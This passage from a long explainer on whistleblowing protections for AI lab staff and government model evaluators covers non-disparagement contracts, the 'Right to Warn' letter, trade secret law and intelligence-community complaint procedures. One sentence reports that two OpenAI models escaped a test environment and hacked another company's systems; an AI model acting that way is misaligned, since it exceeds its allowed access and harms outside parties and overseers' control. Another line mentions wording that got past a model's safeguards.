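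Some former employees received an email from OpenAI releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, while others learned only that the company did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One former employee pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Another wanted to announce his release but realised that he still could not admit the agreement had existed, so he wrote to the company for permission. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. When it was published, five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

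It isn't clear how much the non-disparagement clause kept people quiet. A former employee who had signed it commented under the post that lawyers thought the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. This person had never expected it to cover fair criticism, and said three other pressures did more to discourage criticism. The first was ordinary confidentiality, which rules out criticism based on anything seen inside the company. The second was the labs' informal power, for example to collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends still at the lab. The third was a general wish among researchers to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

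That is only one person's experience, but the point about confidentiality follows from the contracts. After OpenAI's retreat, former staff could criticise the company using public facts but still could not describe dangers they had seen at work. Although Kokotajlo had risked almost all his savings to avoid the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined.

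### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others also asked the labs to loosen their confidentiality rules. Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at the lab. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

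Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
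3. Staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they personally thought it right, and that leaks from a leading lab could themselves be dangerous. He also thought it would damage an informal bargain that had served people worried about AI well, in which lab leaders let them voice their fears publicly as long as they kept company secrets.

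Achiam overstated how much the letter's signatories asked for. They accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But the letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If the employee decides alone, Achiam's worry resembles Judge Wilkinson's about leaks of classified information. The evaluator could satisfy both sides by disclosing publicly that managers had overruled a failed test, while withholding the wording that got past the model's safeguards.

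The letter was a request for voluntary promises, and OpenAI did not adopt the four principles in its reply. A spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company agreed rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A few weeks later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained that parts of OpenAI's contracts were illegal. They filed the complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments. Their lawyers sent the SEC's chairman a follow-up letter on July 1, 2024, which *The Washington Post* reported on July 13. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* says the letter urged the SEC to enforce its rules swiftly and aggressively.

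The law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's employment agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
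- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement is probably the most harmful of these. An employee who complied would have to warn the company before reporting it, and managers could then refuse consent or look for a reason to dismiss her. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights.

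These are allegations by the whistleblowers' lawyers, and the complaint itself is confidential. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about them, asking for the revised contracts and for records of every request since 2023 by an employee who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). Altman said publicly in August that in May OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. Those changes addressed the earlier scandal better than they addressed the complaint, which also concerned confidentiality.

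### What these contracts cannot lawfully forbid

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can violate it through the wording of a contract alone. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy technology company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees waive whistleblower rewards.

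Rule 21F-17 protects reports of possible securities law violations. If the evaluator's lab had falsely told investors that the model passed its weapons tests, she could tell the SEC, and the lab could not use her contract to stop her. If the lab had not misled investors, the rule would probably not help her, even if the model was dangerous.

A second limit concerns trade secrets. A trade secret is business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect, such as the method a lab uses to train a model. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code has given people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they meet three conditions:

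1. They disclose the secret in confidence.
2. They disclose it to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
3. Their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers trade secrets in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade secret case.

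The evaluator could therefore take her test report to a lawyer to find out whether the lab had broken the law. She would have no immunity if she took it to a journalist. She might also have none if she took it to a government official, because no law clearly forbids what her managers did, and a danger alone does not count as a suspected violation of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect some reports of dangers that are not violations.

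The immunity may not prevent a lawsuit against her either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case early because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified. Section 1833(b) also mentions only trade secret law, so a company can still try to sue for breach of contract. A court may refuse to enforce a contract that blocks reports of crime to the authorities, but the employee might have to pay a lawyer to establish that.

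California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has since 2022 barred employers from offering separation agreements that stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that limits what a departing worker can say about workplace conditions must state that she may still disclose such acts. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. Piper reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees seven days to sign long and complex documents, which barely meets that minimum.

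California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a whistleblower can look for a job at another lab. SB 53 goes further and bars contracts that stop the small group of people it covers from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. For everyone else, most of these limits apply only if a law was broken. None of them would protect the evaluator if she told the public that her managers had lawfully ignored a failed test.

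### What lab staff still risk

A lab that believes a former employee has revealed secrets can ask a court for damages and an injunction, an order to stop. Under federal trade secret law, if she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount. The court can issue an injunction early in a case, before anyone has decided whether the disclosure was justified. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so defending the case could cost her a lot of money even if she won.

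A company may not need to sue current employees, because it can discipline or dismiss them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on an OpenAI safety team, wrote a memo warning that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough against foreign spies. He shared it with the board after a serious security incident. By his account, summarised by thezvi, HR gave him an official warning, and OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information.

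Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. He also said a manager told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure. No court has tested either account, but the dispute shows how an employer can cite a broad duty of confidentiality to justify a dismissal that may have had another cause. He was about to reach his one-year vesting cliff, with nearly $1 million in equity at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

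Lab staff who steal trade secrets can face prison as well as a lawsuit, just as cleared staff can face prison for leaking. Section 1832 of Title 18 makes trade secret theft a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, the same as for each count under the Espionage Act provisions that apply to leakers. It covers copying a secret or passing it on without permission, as well as attempts and conspiracies. Prosecutors have used it against AI staff. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of trade secret theft and economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese technology companies.

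But prosecutors must prove much more about a defendant's purpose than under the Espionage Act. The defendant must have intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must have intended or known that this would harm the owner. Someone who sells a lab's code to a rival meets both conditions. The evaluator would know that her warning might hurt the lab's sales, but she would not be trying to make anyone money. Her test results might not be a trade secret, although the lab could argue that they are.

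A lab employee would face more legal risk if she gave a reporter the lab's training code to prove her point. Publication would give competitors something valuable, and prosecutors could argue that she intended this. Lab staff can therefore face criminal as well as civil risk, though the risk is almost entirely civil for someone who reveals only what a warning needs. For a cleared government employee, even a careful warning to the press could be a felony if it revealed classified facts about national defense.

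### The companies' published policies

A lab can also promise more protection than the law requires. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers all OpenAI personnel, including agents and interns, and applies to concerns about the safety or social effects of the company's technology as well as ordinary misconduct. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith and allows anonymous reports.

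In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any leading lab. The group had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version, so it was partly judging how well the company had taken its advice. Even so, publishing the policy lets outsiders check its wording and job candidates read it before accepting an offer.

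Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The company had already described three main internal channels for raising safety concerns, with confidentiality for people who use them. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision followed similar steps by Anthropic.

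Anthropic has also used non-disparagement clauses. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private. It also said the policy applied only to its own employees, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records. An outside tester who found a dangerous ability in one of its models could not rely on it.

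Google and Meta have published general codes of conduct that tell staff to report violations and forbid retaliation for doing so. These codes do not focus on AI risks, so an employee concerned about a lawful but dangerous model has less policy to cite than she would at OpenAI. However, shares in Meta and in Google's parent company trade on a stock exchange. An employee can normally sell her shares once they have vested and reached her account, without waiting for her employer to arrange a sale, so the threat that OpenAI used in 2024 would be much weaker.

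These are all promises by the employer, and the employer usually also investigates the complaint. If a company breaks its own policy, the employee may have a contract claim but can't count on the remedies a whistleblower statute would provide.

### The July 2026 petition

Lab employees do speak publicly about the dangers of AI. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August, 1,324 employees had signed, according to Willison.

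The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories warned of a "real risk" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown later, but did not ask for an immediate one.

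OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement by name, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new statement (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatures therefore show little about whether staff can disagree with their employers. Signing also didn't require anyone to reveal a secret or accuse a particular company.

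Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The count comes from a copy of the list saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some of the anonymous signatories may have worked at Google or Meta, which had not endorsed the statement, and others may have wanted privacy. But if that many people preferred to sign a general appeal anonymously when two of the largest labs supported it, the evaluator would have good reason to hesitate before accusing her own managers of ignoring a failed test.

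## Authorised channels for people who hold secrets

The evaluator at the agency can warn fewer people than her counterpart at the lab, because she can take classified evidence only to people the law allows to receive it. Who those people are depends on which part of the government employs her.

### Which law covers which employee

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers Energy Department employees who work outside its intelligence office. They can take classified evidence to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. They can also take it to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. For example, an employee could brief a committee in a secure room on test results that the Energy Department had classified. She could not rely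 on this provision if her report drew on a CIA source inside a foreign weapons program.

Now suppose she works for the National Security Agency, one of the 18 agencies and offices in the intelligence community. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the agency's staff. Her main route to Congress is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Later laws protect intelligence staff from reprisal when they speak to a member of the intelligence committees. But this protection covers only people who follow the procedures for safeguarding secrets (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*).

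The Whistleblower Protection Act has its own rules for classified disclosures, so DeVine's description of it as a law for people who work in an unclassified environment is too narrow.

| Employee | Main law on reporting | Inspector general | Classified evidence that may go to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence community | Whistleblower Protection Act | Her own agency's | Material classified by a non-intelligence agency that reveals no intelligence sources or methods |
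| CIA officer | 1998 Act | The CIA's or the intelligence community's | Urgent concerns, to the intelligence committees |
| Civilian at the National Security Agency or another Defense Department intelligence agency | 1998 Act | The Defense Department's or the intelligence community's | Urgent concerns, to the intelligence committees |
| FBI employee | A separate FBI statute and the 1998 Act | The Justice Department's or the intelligence community's | Urgent concerns, to the intelligence committees |
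| Member of the armed forces | Military Whistleblower Protection Act | A military inspector general | Lawful communications, but the Act has no procedure for secrets |

Under the FBI statute, employees can also make disclosures to congressional committees other than the intelligence committees. Jill Fields, a former supervisory analyst, used the statute in October 2026 to tell a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that officials had ordered investigations of protesters because of their speech, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026).

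Contractors' employees can use the 1998 Act too, so an engineer at an AI lab who works on a National Security Agency contract could report a danger in that work. Reports about her employer's other government contracts might not qualify. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes a complaint that a defense contractor had used top secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. The office could not treat the complaint as an urgent concern because the complainant's employer was outside the intelligence community. It passed the allegation to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

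### The 1998 Act, step by step

Before 1998, intelligence staff had no statutory procedure for taking secrets to Congress. The Act created one for an "urgent concern". PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reprints the current definition, which has three parts:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, if it affects national security and is more than a "difference of opinion" about policy;
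- a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or deliberately withholding an important fact about one;
- reprisal, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern.

The procedure works as follows.

1. The employee gives an inspector general a written complaint. If she can't submit one in writing, the inspector general must write down what she says.
2. She confirms that she intends to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
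3. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency. The intelligence community's inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all 18 agencies and offices.
4. The agency head or Director has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
5. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee may contact the committees directly. She must first send the agency head or Director a statement of her complaint and notice of her plan, through the inspector general. She must then obtain and follow that official's directions on security.

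A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days of step 2. There is no deadline for the security directions in step 5. The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. The employee may tell the committees that she has filed a complaint, and when, without revealing what is in it. No court can review what the inspector general or agency head does under this procedure.

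Congress has amended the Act several times. In 2010 it created the intelligence community's inspector general, who can take complaints from any of the 18 agencies and offices. In March 2022 it gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. That December it dropped the requirements that the matter involve classified information and fall under the Director's authority.

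The amendments of December 2024 opened the procedure to former employees. The 14 days now start when the employee confirms that she wants to tell Congress, rather than when the complaint arrives. The amendments also made it lawful for someone without the right clearance to give classified information to an intelligence inspector general, provided she follows the security procedures. She must still store and handle documents properly, so the change would not have protected Thomas Drake from the charge of keeping secret papers at home.

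Few people use the procedure. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, counted 52 complaints to his office in five fiscal years and found "systemic delays" in how it had handled them (Fox 2026, *Statement for the Record*). The office received seven complaints in the six months to March 2026, and none went to Congress. Fox judged three not to be urgent concerns, two came from ineligible people, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

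Fourteen days can also be too short to learn much. In January 2026 Fox received a complaint about how another intelligence agency had investigated staff in the Director's office. He asked that agency's own inspector general for records. That office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had opened a review of the matter eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day Fox had to decide without being confident that he had the evidence he needed. His office has no direct technical access to most records outside the Director's office. If the evaluator's proof were on the National Security Agency's computers, he might have to ask the people she was complaining about to retrieve it.

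### Whether the evaluator's warning is an urgent concern

The definition does not require a violation of law. If the evaluator works at the National Security Agency, she could describe the use of a model that helps people make biological weapons as a serious problem or a deficiency, and that use is plainly a matter of national security.

Her managers would again describe their choice as policy. She would have a good answer if the agency's rules required a model to pass the test, or if whoever approved the model never saw the result. But if she could show only that her managers had read her findings and accepted the risk, an inspector general could reasonably treat the dispute as a difference of opinion.

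The danger must also relate to an intelligence activity, such as using the model to sort intercepted messages. Using it to plan laboratory experiments at the Energy Department probably would not qualify, though she could rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act there. The Office of Legal Counsel (2019), whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, concluded that an urgent concern does not include wrongdoing "arising outside of any intelligence activity". Congress has since loosened other parts of the definition but kept this requirement.

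Her case would be much stronger if the agency had told the intelligence committees that the model passed its tests. A false statement to Congress is itself an urgent concern, so she would not need to win the argument about policy.

If her complaint did not qualify, the intelligence community's inspector general could still investigate it. The office may take complaints from anyone about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety" in activities under the Director's authority. But she might lose the route to Congress. DeVine reads the Act as letting employees inform the committees even if officials decide the matter is not an urgent concern. The inspector general's office, however, publishes a diagram in which such a decision ends the procedure. DeVine's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but no court can review the decision, so the office's reading is the one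 that would affect her.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Donald Trump had used a July phone call to press Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

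Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. According to DeVine, White House lawyers told Maguire that much of it was protected by executive privilege, the President's power to keep some communications confidential. Maguire also consulted the Office of Legal Counsel. On September 3 it advised that the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, and that he therefore did not have to send the complaint to Congress.

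On September 9 Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee that the complaint existed. He relied on a separate duty to report unresolved disputes with the Director to Congress. The administration gave the committees the complaint on September 25, about a month after Maguire received it. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later.

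Officials in Trump's second administration say that Atkinson abused the procedure. The ODNI press release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) says that he interviewed only four people, none of whom had first-hand knowledge of the call, and never asked for the record of the call. It also says the complainant had spoken to Democratic congressional staff beforehand and kept this from Atkinson's investigators.

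The complainant should have disclosed that contact, and Atkinson could have asked for the record. But he had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, not whether it was true. The White House's account of the call, published that September, confirmed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden.

In response to this dispute, the 2022 amendment stopped government lawyers from overruling an inspector general about what counts as an urgent concern. But a Director could still refuse to forward a complaint, and the employee could not ask a court to review the refusal.

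### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who was Director of National Intelligence until June 2026, stalled at step 5. An intelligence employee alleged that the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report had been restricted for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department for the same reason.

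The employee's lawyers set out the history in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), which quotes Fox's letter to Congress and the reply from Gabbard's general counsel. The main events were:

- **May 21, 2025:** The employee completed the complaint.
- **June 4:** Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible.
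- **June 6:** The employee asked for Gabbard's directions on how to contact the committees securely.
- **June 9:** Johnson received new evidence and decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. The lawyers say nobody told their client, despite the rule about giving notice within three days.
- **June onwards:** Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for the directions at least once a month.
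- **February 2, 2026:** Fox made the complaint available to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They could read it but not take notes.

The complaint took 257 days to reach anyone in Congress. Gabbard gave final approval only on January 30, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

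Gabbard denied causing the delay. She said she knew about the complaint in June and believed the investigation had ended, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. She told Fox in December that she had not known about the outstanding request and would provide the directions as soon as practicable, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Her general counsel blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers say the original form was one page and contained none of the most restricted material, which investigators asked for later.

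The general counsel also pointed out, correctly, that the text of the law sets no deadline for security directions. But if a Director can wait indefinitely to give them, the employee's right to contact the committees directly is worth very little. His office also warned that the employee or a lawyer could face criminal charges for revealing classified material in a briefing, according to Newsday.

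The complaint may have been weak. Fox wrote that he would not have called it urgent but respected his predecessor's decision, and the Republicans who led the intelligence committees backed Gabbard. But a weak complaint would not justify the delay, because the direct route exists for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible.

Gabbard also controlled the complaint's route, although it concerned her. When a complaint creates a conflict of interest for the head of an agency such as the National Security Agency, the Act lets that person return it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence instead. The Act names no substitute for when the Director has the conflict.

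In late February, the Gang of Eight had still seen only a heavily redacted version of the employee's complaint, according to letters quoted in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Gabbard's office had refused to give them the full intelligence report behind it, citing executive privilege. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, asked whether the President had actually claimed that privilege.

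If the evaluator's warning took as long, the agency could use the dangerous model for more than eight months before anyone in Congress read her complaint. She could shorten the wait by telling committee members on the first day that she had filed one. They could then start asking questions, although they would not know what the complaint said.

### How independent inspectors general are

An employee who uses these channels relies on the inspector general to resist pressure from senior officials, but the intelligence community's inspector general works under the general supervision of the Director of National Intelligence. The Director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The President alone can remove the inspector general and must give the committees detailed reasons at least 30 days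 beforehand.

A similar rule protects inspectors general in other departments. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 of them without the required notice. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025). They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department, whose office receives urgent concerns from the National Security Agency.

Eight of the 17 inspectors general sued. Spector reported for Reuters that on September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. The Justice Department had argued that the President could remove inspectors general at any time and that the notice requirement was separate.

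But Reyes refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". She saw little use in reinstating them because Trump could dismiss them again after giving proper notice. She put the case on hold without deciding whether they could recover back pay. Her ruling suggests that a President who ignores the notice rule risks a lawsuit over pay but can still choose when an inspector general leaves.

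Fox's appointment raises a separate doubt because he was a senior adviser to Gabbard before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025, according to ODNI's *Inspector General*. Gabbard had also placed another adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office in May 2025, while the employee was still completing the complaint about her. Her press secretary said that Kirk had found evidence of politicisation there. Mark Greenblatt, one of the inspectors general Trump dismissed, objected to both appointments. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, he called it "deeply problematic" to put people with evident political loyalties in such an office.

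Fox has since shown some independence. He kept asking for Gabbard's security directions, and he sent Congress a complaint he considered non-urgent, with a chronology that embarrassed his former boss. In June 2026 he told the House Intelligence Committee that weak oversight of intelligence had become a serious national security risk, and he asked for criminal investigators of his own. However, his main example of obstruction was another agency's treatment of Gabbard's staff, and his written statement did not mention her delay.

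Gabbard left office that month, and Jay Clayton was Director by October. Fox would probably give the evaluator a fair hearing if her complaint were about a manager at the National Security Agency. But if the Director or the President had personally approved the model, she would be asking Fox to challenge the official who supervises him or the one who can dismiss him.

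## Loss of a security clearance as retaliation

Suppose the evaluator at the agency takes her test results to an inspector general and her managers want to punish her for it. Instead of dismissing her outright, the agency can revoke her security clearance. She then can't open her own files or meet the basic requirement of her job, and the agency can remove her for lacking a clearance, however good her work is.

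A revocation can also hurt a cleared employee's prospects with other employers. Title 50 of the U.S. Code provides for a shared database of clearance decisions, covering both civil servants and contractors' staff, which agencies must check for earlier denials and revocations. She can't apply for a new clearance by herself. An evaluator fired by an AI lab may lose a lot of unvested equity, but she can look for the same work at a rival lab. Someone who has spent her career on classified systems may not have that option.

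### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Courts rarely intervene in clearance decisions, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at the Navy's Trident refit facility. Because of his criminal record, the Navy denied him the clearance his job required, and he lost the job. He had told the Navy that he had paid his debt to society and had not had a problem with alcohol for more than three years. His supervisors vouched for him, according to the Federal Circuit's *Egan v. Department of the Navy* (1986).

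Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Federal Circuit held that the Board could decide whether the Navy had good grounds to deny the clearance. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

Justice Harry Blackmun gave two main reasons in his opinion. First, the Constitution gives the President authority to control access to national security information, and nobody has a right to a clearance. Second, a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, and Blackmun thought an outside body without security expertise could not reasonably review such a prediction. The Board could still check whether the agency had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the agency had followed proper procedures.

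Three justices dissented in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Justice White argued that civil service law already protected sensitive information while giving employees a hearing, so the Court had no need to rewrite it.

Egan was not a whistleblower, and the outcome of his case did not depend on anyone's motives. Blackmun's second reason is much weaker when the dispute is about retaliation. A judge may be badly placed to predict whether the evaluator will leak secrets, but judges regularly decide whether an employer's stated reason for punishing someone was the real one. But the two questions can overlap. If the agency says it revoked her clearance because she mishandled a secret file, a judge might have to assess how serious the lapse was before deciding whether the agency's reason was a pretext.

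Officials now cite *Egan* to claim broad presidential power over foreign policy and national security. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended in a statute. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) noted that Fisher had examined more than 180 judicial decisions and found that people often misrepresent *Egan*.

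### How later courts have applied it

*Egan* concerned the powers of an administrative board, but courts have applied its reasoning to their own power to review clearance decisions. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, a 2025 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces this history in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit has refused to review the grounds for clearance decisions in discrimination cases and in challenges under general administrative law. In *Lee*, it extended the rule to claims that a revocation violated the Constitution.

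The rule also applies outside Washington. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit in Chicago ruled against a former Department of Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit has allowed two kinds of legal challenge involving security clearances. In *Greenberg* (1993), it agreed to consider whether questions asked in the clearance process violated employees' constitutional rights. The employees were challenging the government's methods, not its judgment about any one person. In *Rattigan* (2012), it held that an employee could bring a discrimination claim if a colleague had knowingly given false information to security officials.

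*Rattigan* could matter to the evaluator if a manager invented a story that she had taken secret files home. But she would still need a law that lets her sue. Rattigan had one because he alleged discrimination, but the intelligence whistleblower statutes don't give her an equivalent right.

Congress could probably change this. The D.C. Circuit said in *Lee* that courts have no workable standards for reviewing clearance decisions "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion". A narrow law could let a judge decide whether a disclosure caused the revocation and award money if it did, while the agency would still decide who has access to secrets. That would address most of Blackmun's concern about outsiders making security predictions.

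### The directive and the two statutes

In October 2012, President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19). It prohibited agencies from retaliating against employees for protected disclosures through clearance decisions or job actions, and created a panel of inspectors general to review complaints. Congress wrote similar protections into law in July 2014.

The first statute, section 3234 of Title 50, covers job actions in the intelligence community, such as dismissals, demotions, transfers, pay decisions and poor performance reviews. The current text, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* in the U.S. Code, also protects contractors' employees. A contractor may not retaliate even if an agency official requests it, unless the official has authority to order it and leaves the contractor no choice. The section excludes the FBI and does not protect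 agency employees in policy-making posts.

The second statute, section 3341(j), covers clearances across the executive branch, including those of contractors' staff. Officials with power over clearances may not take, withhold or threaten action on someone's clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure.

Both statutes would cover the evaluator's warning if she reasonably believed it showed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The warning would not have to qualify as an urgent concern. She could take it to a supervisor in her chain of command or an inspector general. Both statutes also protect disclosures made in the normal course of an employee's duties, so her agency could not defeat her claim by arguing that testing models was her job. Staff at private labs do not always have that protection.

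Section 3234 expressly protects a disclosure to a member of an intelligence committee, but section 3341(j) does not list such members as recipients. It protects people who follow the urgent concern procedure, and adds that nothing in its list authorises action against someone who lawfully informs Congress. That wording should protect an employee's clearance if she speaks to a committee member directly, but her claim would be less certain than one over a demotion under section 3234.

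There are two larger gaps:

- An employee cannot appeal a suspension of her clearance during an investigation if it lasts a year or less. The agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security.
- Neither statute applies if the agency dismisses her at the same time under certain special powers, including those of the CIA director and the Director of National Intelligence. In most cases the official must decide that the dismissal serves the interests of the United States. The agency must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days.

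Because of the second gap, an agency can get around the protection against milder punishments by imposing the harshest one. A court may still require the agency to hear an appeal. In July 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Director's office to let intelligence officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired them over work on diversity and accessibility. The government has asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

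### A complaint, step by step

Suppose the agency suspends the evaluator's clearance, investigates her for a year and then revokes it.

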